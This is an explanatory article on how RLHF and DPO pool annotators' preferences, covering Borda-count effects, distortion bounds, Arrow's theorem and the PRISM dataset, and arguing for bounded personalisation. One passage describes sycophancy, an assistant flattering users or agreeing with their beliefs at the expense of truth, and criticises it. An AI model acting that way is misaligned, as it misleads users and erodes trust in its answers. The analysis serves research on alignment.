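# Why alignment to average human preferences fails individual users, and why unstated personal preferences are hard to infer

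## How assistants learn from many people's judgements, and what a personal preference is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that compute how probable each possible next word is in any stretch of text. After its first training on web text, a model is good at continuing text but not necessarily useful to someone with a question. Developers make it much more useful by showing people alternative answers, recording which ones they prefer, and adjusting the model until it writes more answers like those. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

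The people who make these comparisons are called annotators. Developers usually merge all the annotators' judgements and train one model on the result, with no record of who made which judgement. This is population-level alignment, and it applies the same standard of a good answer to every user. Personalisation means changing a model's answers to fit what one user prefers. Population-level alignment can serve an individual badly even when it works as designed, and personalisation is difficult whenever the user has never said what they want.

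### One comparison, followed through training

Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives three steps in three lines. Answer B gives the same steps and explains the chemistry behind each. An annotator reads both and picks A.

Developers collect such choices because, as Lambert explains, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Most of the data for the leading assistants comes from paid professionals, though ChatGPT has also shown ordinary users two answers side by side, and other products collect a thumbs up or down. Some early projects had annotators grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers then reduced the grade to a binary choice for training, so strong and slight preferences for the same answer were recorded identically.

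The best-documented case is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score.

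Scores and choices are different kinds of thing, so something has to connect them. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

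Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes a penalty, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function from the formula above. If a is the chosen answer about the wine stain, the penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when a's is higher by 1, and 1.31 when b's is higher by 1. Each training step therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, with the strongest push where the current scores have the order wrong. If a is chosen in 70 of a hundred comparisons of this pair, the best fit puts its score ahead by log(70/30), about 0.85, which is the lead at which the formula gives 70%.

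The model that writes the answers is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

that is, the average score minus a charge for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. Without the charge, the policy would drift towards text on which the reward model's scores are no longer reliable.

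When β is small, an answer preferred by a clear but ordinary majority of annotators can become practically the only one users get. The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy's probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model produces answers a and b equally often, and the reward for answer a is higher by about 0.85. At β = 1, the best policy produces answer a 70% of the time, the same rate at which annotators preferred it. At β = 0.1, it produces answer a nearly 4,800 times as often as answer b.

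Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the exact solution to express the score in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which takes a great deal of computation even to estimate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. The remaining penalty contains only the policy, the reference model and the recorded choices, so developers can train the policy on it directly. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement learning route on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it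 as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. DPO makes no difference to an individual user, because it uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and pools people's judgements just as thoroughly.

This approach is still in use. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) starts from the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry penalty. Developers now also train on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a passing software test, and many projects replace some or all of the human annotators with AI models. According to Lambert, the makers of the latest assistants have not made public how they mix human and machine judgements.

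### Where the annotator drops out

The training penalty is calculated from a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with no information about who made the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affected a judgement but that the reward model does not receive. The annotator's identity is the clearest example.

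The 70 choices out of 100 could have come from a hundred annotators who all leaned mildly towards short answers, each picking a about 70% of the time. Or 70 of them might always pick a and the other 30 always pick b. Both cases give the same records and the same fitted lead of 0.85, but that score describes every annotator fairly in the first case and none of them in the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an invented example with more at stake. A company runs a chatbot for students applying to college and trains it on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, and the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. Income shaped the feedback and never reached the reward model.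 (The fitted scores follow a specific voting rule, the Borda count, which has consequences of its own.)

Annotators in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their disagreements mix real differences of preference with mistakes and arbitrary choices. The training data could hardly separate the two because, to save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one of its 40 or so contractors. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the annotators they had been trained on. So a good deal of what one annotator likes carries over to another, which is evidence that pooled training has some value. But these figures are averages over contractors who had all passed the same screening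 test, and the models could still be consistently and badly wrong about a few people.

The annotators were also not the users, so they had to read a stranger's prompt and guess what its writer wanted, without seeing the context in which the answer would appear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, and thought it impossible to train one system aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

### Whose preference, and when

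"What people prefer" can refer to the whole population, a group, one person, or one person in one situation. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes a personal reward as r(x, y, u), which adds the user u to the pooled reward r(x, y).

For the population, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the social preference as an average of personal ones:

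π_s(y|c) = E_u[π_p(y|u, c)]

where c is the context and π_p the distribution of answers that suits user u. If 70 people want only a and 30 want only b, the average is 70/30, which suits no one. A policy that reproduced it faithfully would give the people who want explanations the wrong answer seven times out of ten. Getting the population exactly right is therefore no guarantee of getting any person right.

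Group preferences fall between the average and the individual. Chemistry teachers may lean towards b more than the public does, and a system that knows a user is a chemistry teacher can use that. This helps because, as Xie and colleagues point out, one user's feedback is often too sparse to learn from, and feedback from similar users can fill the gap. But a chemistry teacher who just wants the steps will still be given the chemistry. Some groups share only a temporary purpose, like the people who open a therapy chatbot and all want it to behave like a therapist for that hour.

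One person's preferences also vary with the situation. The same teacher wants three lines while her guests are still at the table and the full explanation when she is preparing a lesson. Siththaranjan and colleagues list even the day of the week as possible hidden context. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, adds that preferences drift during and after labelling, and shift with the framing of the choice. A reward that takes the user as an input therefore solves only part of the pooling problem, because it still averages over all of that user's situations unless the prompt reveals which one applies.

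### Stated and unstated preferences, knowing and acting

A preference is explicit if the person has stated it, as when a dinner guest tells her host that she dislikes coriander. It is implicit if she says nothing and pushes the coriander to the edge of her plate. She dislikes it just as much, but the host has only indirect evidence, which could also mean that she is full or took the coriander for a garnish.

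Explicit preferences are easy to write down. Guan and colleagues represent them as a list of stances between −1 and 1, one for each quality an answer can have. They score an answer by multiplying each stance by how much of that quality the answer has, then adding the results. Suppose a user has a stance of −0.8 on length and +0.3 on technical detail. A short answer rated 0.2 for length and 0.1 for detail scores −0.13. A long one rated 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.48, so the short answer scores higher even though the user likes detail. The stances may change with the topic or with the answer's other qualities (a user who likes brevity may accept a long answer from an expert). Most studies hold them fixed because letting them vary is complicated.

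A system has to infer implicit preferences from evidence such as past conversations, social media posts, clicks, and the user's age or profession. Guan and colleagues use "implicit preference" to mean this evidence, but it is safer to distinguish the preference from the evidence, because the same evidence can come from users with different preferences.

Preference inference is working out what a user prefers from evidence, as when a host sees coriander left on a guest's plate and concludes that she dislikes it. Preference following is acting on a known preference, as when the host leaves coriander out of the next meal. Either step can fail alone, since the host might infer correctly and then forget, or might leave out an ingredient that the guest in fact likes. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a user complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical, and elsewhere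 picks practical tips over history. The assistant infers that the user wants practical, accessible answers. When the user later asks about blockchain, the assistant follows this preference by favouring a comparison with a shared notebook over one about cryptographic hashing. Testing only the final answer doesn't show which step failed, and giving the model the preference in advance tests only following.

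### Taste and fact

Whether the short or the long answer about the wine stain is better depends on the user's taste. An answer that recommended mixing bleach with vinegar would be wrong for every user, even those who liked its style, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Personalisation should cover matters of taste but not factual accuracy.

Comparison data mix preferences with judgements of fact. Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better, unlike a sum in arithmetic. But annotators also compare answers that contain facts, and their choice yields a single score that combines accuracy, tone, length and the influence of the annotator's own background. The chosen answer may be wrong, because it only has to be better than the alternative. Widely held beliefs can also be false, so popularity can't replace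 checking the facts. Rafailov and colleagues note that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody should want a model that asserts it in half of its answers.

The danger is greater with a single user, because people like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy means agreeing too readily with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, at the expense of truth. A system that treated a wish to be agreed with as an ordinary preference, like a preference for short answers, would become sycophantic by satisfying it. Guan and colleagues therefore rank helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness above personal preferences, which a system may follow only within those limits.

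The limits of personalisation are not always easy to see. In one example given of good personalisation, users ask what happens after death, and one gets an account of brain activity ceasing while another gets an assurance from scripture. An assistant can tactfully choose which subject to raise with a believer, but telling each user, in its own voice, that what they already believe is true goes beyond tact, and the example comes close to doing that.

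When a user differs from the majority only in taste, there is no good reason to override that user's preference, but training on pooled judgements does so anyway. What information about an individual do developers lose when they pool judgements? Can a system recover it for one user, including what the user has never put into words?

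## What one reward function learns from people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, even when annotators disagree about it. The score therefore combines their conflicting judgments by some rule, which the developers may not have chosen. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified the rule, and several groups have since worked out its drawbacks.

### Pooled training ranks answers by Borda count

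Take one prompt and a list of n possible answers. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the answers on the list:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, across all annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts, given unlimited data and an even spread of comparisons.

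The proof starts with the best fit, where the average win rate that the scores predict for an answer equals its average win rate in the data. Otherwise, a small change to the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always brings a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often on average must have the higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO ranks answers in the same order. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists RLHF among the machine-learning systems that carry out a voting rule, whether or not their designers intended it.

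The theorem describes what a reward model would learn from unlimited data. A real reward model has limited data and may not match the Borda order, but collecting more comparisons of the same kind only moves it closer.

The Borda count does not measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If people always choose the answer they value more, each person adds to an answer's count only the share of listed answers they like less. A user's favourite answer therefore gets the same amount from that user whether it is slightly better than the rest or the only useful one. In the college-aid example, telling students about the Pell Grant has the higher average utility but the lower Borda count, because richer students outnumber those who need the grant.

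Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of the users in that example might come from high-income families, but they don't assign numbers to the utilities. Shirali and colleagues give numbers for a similar case. Nine users in ten value one answer at 0.5 and another at 1. The tenth also values the first at 0.5, but finds the second offensive and values it at −10. The average utility is 0.5 for the first answer and −0.1 for the second, yet the second wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score.

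Giving more weight to strong feelings also has dangers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences. They also point out that the Borda count already rewards a kind of exaggeration, since annotators can help a favourite answer by misreporting their opinions of its rivals.

Borda count sometimes ranks answers in the same order as average utility. Each person's utility for an answer is the answer's average utility plus that person's deviation from it. The two orders match if the deviations are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. Annotators who misjudged every answer by a random amount of similar size would meet this condition, but differences of taste usually won't. The Pell Grant matters a great deal to some students and hardly at all to others, while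 a reminder about application deadlines matters to nearly everyone, so opinions vary more about an answer on the grant. Deviations also aren't independent, since someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theory on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an option at its number. From 0.8 up, half the choices treated the option as worth twice its number and half treated it as worth nothing, so the average value still equalled the option's number and rose smoothly to 1. But the Borda count fell at 0.8 from about 0.9 to about 0.45, and the learned scores fell with it.

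### Three summary lengths

Shirali and colleagues give an example small enough to work through in full. A model can write a short, a medium or a long summary, and its users come in three equally common types, with these utilities:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

Each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own utilities. Between medium and short, types A and C prefer medium by 1 and pick it 73.1% of the time, while type B prefers short by 3 and picks medium 4.7% of the time, so medium wins 50.3% of the pooled comparisons. Medium also wins 50.3% against long, where types B and C prefer medium by 1 and type A prefers long by 3. Short and long split their comparisons evenly. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count, and the reward function scores it highest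 even though its average utility is the lowest.

The shape of the logistic curve explains this. A user with no preference picks medium half the time. Types A and C each prefer medium by 1, which raises each type's probability of picking it by 23.1 percentage points, or 46.2 points in total. Type B's preference against medium is three times as strong, but it lowers B's probability by only 45.3 points, because a probability can't go below zero. A and C together therefore narrowly outweigh B.

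Giving everyone a medium summary yields an average utility of 1. The best single length, short or long, yields 4/3. Giving each user their own favourite yields (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3. So pooling badly costs a third of a point, and serving everyone alike costs a further one and two-thirds, five times as much. (All of this presumes that annotators saw summaries of clearly different lengths, which real datasets do not guarantee.)

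Averaging this way assumes that utilities can be compared across people, so that a 4 for type A is worth as much as a 4 for type B. Annotators' comparisons alone cannot establish this, because they show how decisively each person chooses, and a careful annotator with mild preferences can choose as decisively as a careless one with strong preferences.

The assumption matters much more for the loss from bad pooling than for the loss from serving everyone alike. If developers replace medium summaries with long ones, type A gains 3 while types B and C lose 1 each. That is an improvement only if A's gain really outweighs the other two losses. If they then replace long summaries with each user's favourite, A keeps 4, B goes from 0 to 4 and C from 0 to 1. Nobody loses, so we can call this change an improvement without comparing gains and losses between people.

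The damage also depends on how strongly developers optimize the policy for high scores. Medium summaries lead by only about 0.013 in the fitted score. Suppose the reference model writes all three lengths equally often, and the penalty for moving away from it has a coefficient of 0.1. The trained policy then writes medium summaries 36% of the time, up from 33%. Nearly all users get medium summaries only if the coefficient is close to zero. At 0.1, a policy trained on the true averages would write them less than 2% of the time, so pooled training has learned little that is useful here.

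### The ranking depends on which answers annotators saw

A Borda count averages over an answer's rivals, and developers decide which rivals appear in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. If the third answer, which is nobody's favourite, makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison and the other two are equally common, pooled training ranks the second answer top. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer ranks top instead, because it beats the third more often than the second does. Nobody's preferences have changed, and unlimited data would not remove the effect.

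Even a change in how erratically people choose can reorder the answers. With all three sampled equally, pooled training ranks the first answer above the second. If the same users chose more erratically, with every utility gap counting for half as much, the second would rank above the first.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same fragility in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough.

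One question, put to 5,101 people, was how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With even sampling, the Borda count ranked the third of four options first, though it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The fourth option, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. The reversals can therefore occur with real survey data as well as with invented numbers. But these figures don't measure how often deployed assistants go wrong, because survey options are not chatbot answers and the utilities came from a statistical model of the responses.

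### Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

A better formula could not recover the average utility from the same records, because populations with different averages can produce the same data when nobody records who made which choice. Suppose again that answer a wins 70% of its comparisons with answer b. This would happen if every user preferred a by 0.85. It would also happen if 80% of users preferred a by 1.95 and 20% preferred b by 10, since the 80% would pick a in 87.5% of their comparisons and the rest almost never would. The average preference is 0.85 in favor of a in the first population and 0.44 in favor of b in the second.

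Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can resolve this ambiguity when people always choose the answer they value more, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to any continuous link between utilities and choices.

Knowing which judgements came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If each person judges the pair twice, independently, they pick a both times in 49% of cases in the first population and 61% in the second, where the same people keep choosing a. Shirali and colleagues use such linked judgements to estimate how much utilities vary between users, and add a correction to DPO. The corrected method is still an approximation, but it no longer treats a divided population as uniform.

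A method can recover the average exactly if it has a judgement from every type of user on every pair and keeps only the cases where all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types pick a rather than all picking b are exp(Σ_u [r(a, u) − r(b, u)]), which depends only on the sum of the individual differences. For short against medium summaries, the sum is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so when the three types agree, they pick short 73% of the time. Dividing the log-odds by three gives the correct average lead of 1/3.

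In the example, the three types agree in only about 9% of cases, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no consistent method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, can use the cases where the types disagree.

They also tried the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, with artificial users who preferred long, short or mid-length texts. The learned rewards agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary pooling. For the DPO policy's ranking, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To avoid wasting data, they suggest learning a separate reward for each type of user and averaging the results. So even a developer who wants one policy for everyone has a reason to find out which users made which choices.

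### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a partial remedy. It gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single score, and it works without a record of which annotator made which choice. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a set of fixed score levels. When annotators disagree about an answer, a wide spread fits their choices better, and collecting more data does not narrow it.

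They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labels showing which standard applied. A statistic called r² estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the mixture. The lower value on the mixture showed that the method had detected conflicting standards in the data.

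The spread of scores can also help choose between answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The version with fixed score levels did so 13% of the time when the team judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the pessimistic scoring, since the same version preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time without it.

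This is of limited use to an individual user. Short and long summaries have the same spread of utilities, two 0s and a 4, so the method could at best show that people disagree about both, not which user wants which. Pessimistic scoring would pick medium again, because medium is never worth less than 1. That is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it gives types A and B only a quarter of the utility they could have had.

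### How far pooling can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how low the average utility can fall. They put every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and modeled users' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying each utility gap by a constant β. This β measures how reliably choices follow utilities, and is unrelated to the β that penalized movement away from the reference model. At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

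A method's distortion is the best average utility that any single policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user supplies one comparison, then for long lists of answers no method can guarantee less than

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

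which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Unlimited numbers of users do not lower it.

Suppose 19.9% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80.1% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the first group picks it 99.3% of the time and the second group 37.8% of the time, so it wins 50% of the time overall. Ordinary answers also split evenly against each other, so every comparison in the data is a tie. The special answer is worth 0.199 on average, about 2.5 times the 0.080 average of the others, but the data don't distinguish it from them, so a method could find it in a long list only by luck.

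One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses no scores and treats training as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when annotators prefer its answer. The goal is a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies this method with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984. The guarantee follows because the resulting policy at least ties with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. At β = 5, a policy that ties with a rival must deliver at least 40% of that rival's average utility.

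RLHF has weaker guarantees. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or about 6.4 at β = 5, and for large β it is at least roughly β. If that distance is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially in β.

The exponential case uses three answers. Most users love answer c, like answer a slightly and get nothing from answer b, while a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the scores of a and b depend on how each does against c, and b scores slightly higher because the minority likes it so much. But the reference model almost never writes c, and the policy can't move far enough from that model to change this. Between a and b, the policy writes b almost every time, even though b is useless to nearly everyone.

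This failure requires annotators to compare answers very unlike those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare the model's own answers, so their result is weak evidence about pipelines that work this way. Whether RLHF does badly is also disputed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a workshop paper from the same year titled *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to the aim of Nash learning, arguing that preparing for the worst possible opponent is more pessimistic than maximising a reward and may not suit the training of a text generator.

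### What better pooling leaves undone

In the summary-length example, Nash learning does no better than RLHF. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative, so with no limit on how far the policy can move, the unbeatable policy always writes medium summaries. This result is well within the guarantee, since 4/3 divided by 1 is 1.33.

More importantly, distortion compares a method with the best single policy. A method could have a distortion of 1 and still give everyone long summaries, even though types B and C get nothing from them. Gölz and colleagues say a high average is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

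Guarantees for groups only partly address disagreement among users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee holds for the whole population but not for subgroups, and examines whether one method can give the same guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. Training a separate policy for every combination of group memberships can require up to 2^K policies for K groups. Ten groups could need as many as 1,024 policies, each trained on a small fraction of the data. Even people with the same combination of memberships may want different things, so a policy trained for them could still fail some of them.

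### Arrow's theorem

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, begins the case against pooling with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns methods for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow showed that no method can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings:

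- produce a consistent order, so that if x is above y and y is above z, x is above z;
- put x above y whenever everyone does;
- decide between x and y using only how people rank x against y;
- avoid giving one person the power to settle everything.

Gârbacea acknowledges that Arrow's theorem does not transfer directly to RLHF, which fits continuous scores to probabilistic choices. The theorem also covers only methods that use rankings alone. If developers knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, they could average them, and the result would meet natural versions of all four conditions. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt what can be learned from rankings, but it doesn't prove that preferences can't be combined.

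A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi also supports averaging. It shows that if collective preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and are indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, they must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on this result. The theorem does not determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide how much each person's utility counts.

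Arrow's work is still relevant to reward models in more limited ways. Training on pooled preferences breaks his third condition, as when a slightly more common third answer changed the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues also use a robust version of Arrow's theorem in one of their proofs of the limits of anonymous data.

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle when each annotator is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which the first of three answers beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two-thirds of comparisons. To match these results, a reward function would have to score each winner log 2 higher than the loser. Those three differences would add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives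 all three answers the same score and predicts a tie every time.

Dong and colleagues found that the size of this problem depends on how finely the reward model distinguishes answers. A model that treats two different answers as identical cannot learn which one people prefer, but a model that tells more answers apart has more comparisons to fit, including more circular preferences that no set of scores can fit. On ratings of jokes, preferences for sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

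Some voting conditions can be fully restored. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that reweighting the Bradley–Terry penalty makes the learned ranking match unanimous preferences. It also matches the majority's preference on each pair when those preferences form a consistent order. But meeting fair voting conditions does not guarantee that users are served well. Two of the three types prefer medium summaries to short ones, and two prefer medium to long, so a rule that follows the majority will also choose medium.

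### One shared policy or many

Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that alignment becomes a problem of social choice when a system's decisions affect more than one person. One of their test cases is kidney allocation, which needs a common rule because a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to another. A summary's length usually affects only its reader, so type A can have long summaries and type B short ones. Their preferences conflict only because developers give both the same policy.

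Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences under a random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person by lot and does what that person prefers. When an answer concerns only its reader, the system can skip the lottery and follow that reader's preferences, so the reader still gains nothing by misreporting them.

Gârbacea bases the case for personal preferences on examples like this. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled data favours directness. A user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style, and these mismatches add up. Gârbacea calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in only one size. But pooling fails in two different ways. It produces a compromise for the summaries, but sides with the majority on the offensive answer.

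Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps minorities without making things worse for the majority. This is true of summary lengths if the system knows what each user wants. The paper cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. These gains show that information about individuals can be useful, but not that every user benefits.

The case for a shared policy is strongest on matters that affect more people than the user. Shirali and colleagues defend it where a widely accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. Instructions for a weapon, for example, endanger people outside the conversation. Gârbacea largely agrees and proposes "bounded personalization", which sets the same safety limits for everyone and allows individual variation within them. Gârbacea considers filter bubbles, the hardening of existing values and psychological manipulation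 real risks of personalizing further.

The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. The hard cases lie at the boundary, as when a user asks for medical advice without warnings, which is partly a matter of style and partly one of safety. Even within the shared part, someone has to choose how to combine people's views. Averaging has a technical advantage here. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, so we cannot tell from comparisons who is worst off in absolute terms. Shirali and colleagues show that this rules out simply maximising the utility of the worst-off type. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure each person's gain or loss relative to choosing answers at random, which lets them maximise the average while limiting how much any person or group is harmed. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might also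 give disadvantaged people more weight, and call the choice a social question as well as a technical one.

The remaining argument for a shared policy is that a system often knows nothing about the person writing to it, and a wrong guess can be worse than a bland answer. In the summary-length example, though, guesses only need to be slightly better than chance to beat a shared length. Suppose the system identifies a user's type with probability q and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two types. The average utility is then (8q + 1)/3, which exceeds the 4/3 of the best single length once q is above 37.5%. Picking a type at random would already be right 33% of the time. The required accuracy is this low because the worst outcome in this example is a summary worth nothing. If a wrong guess did harm, as when a system mistakes a frightened patient for a doctor, the system would have to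 be right far more often.

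## What preference data record about individuals

A system can't give long summaries to the users who want them until it finds out who those users are, and most preference data don't help it do that. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) count 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators in Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, but the records don't show which choices came from the same person.

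Knowing who made each choice helps only if each person made several. Someone who doesn't care whether answers are formal will still pick the same style by chance in at least 13 of 19 comparisons about one time in six. With 67 comparisons, an equally lopsided result happens about one time in 300. The answers being compared also have to differ in the way being studied. A user who only compares summaries of medium length reveals nothing about her preferred length, however many comparisons she makes.

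### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to keep track of individuals. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and gave each a pseudonymous ID. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations on subjects of their choice, though they were asked to make two about personal values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, and each rating is linked to the participant who gave it.

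No model suited everyone. The model that US participants chose most often would win 45% of the time against three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. Part of the reason is that people asked about different things, and models are better at some subjects than others. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences also differed among people who asked nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists.

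Participants said in a survey beforehand how important it was that a model be factual, creative, well written and so on. Their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation, so it doesn't prove that people misdescribe their own tastes. Still, a developer can't safely use the survey in place of participants' ratings of the responses.

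PRISM contains little data about each individual. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the median participant made 19 comparisons, and only one person judged each prompt. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. The limit was sensible for studying values, but it makes PRISM nearly useless for learning who wants long answers.

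### Candidate answers with the same outlook

Zhang and colleagues found that the answers in such datasets tend to express similar values, even when many models wrote them. They looked at two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as autonomy and tolerance.

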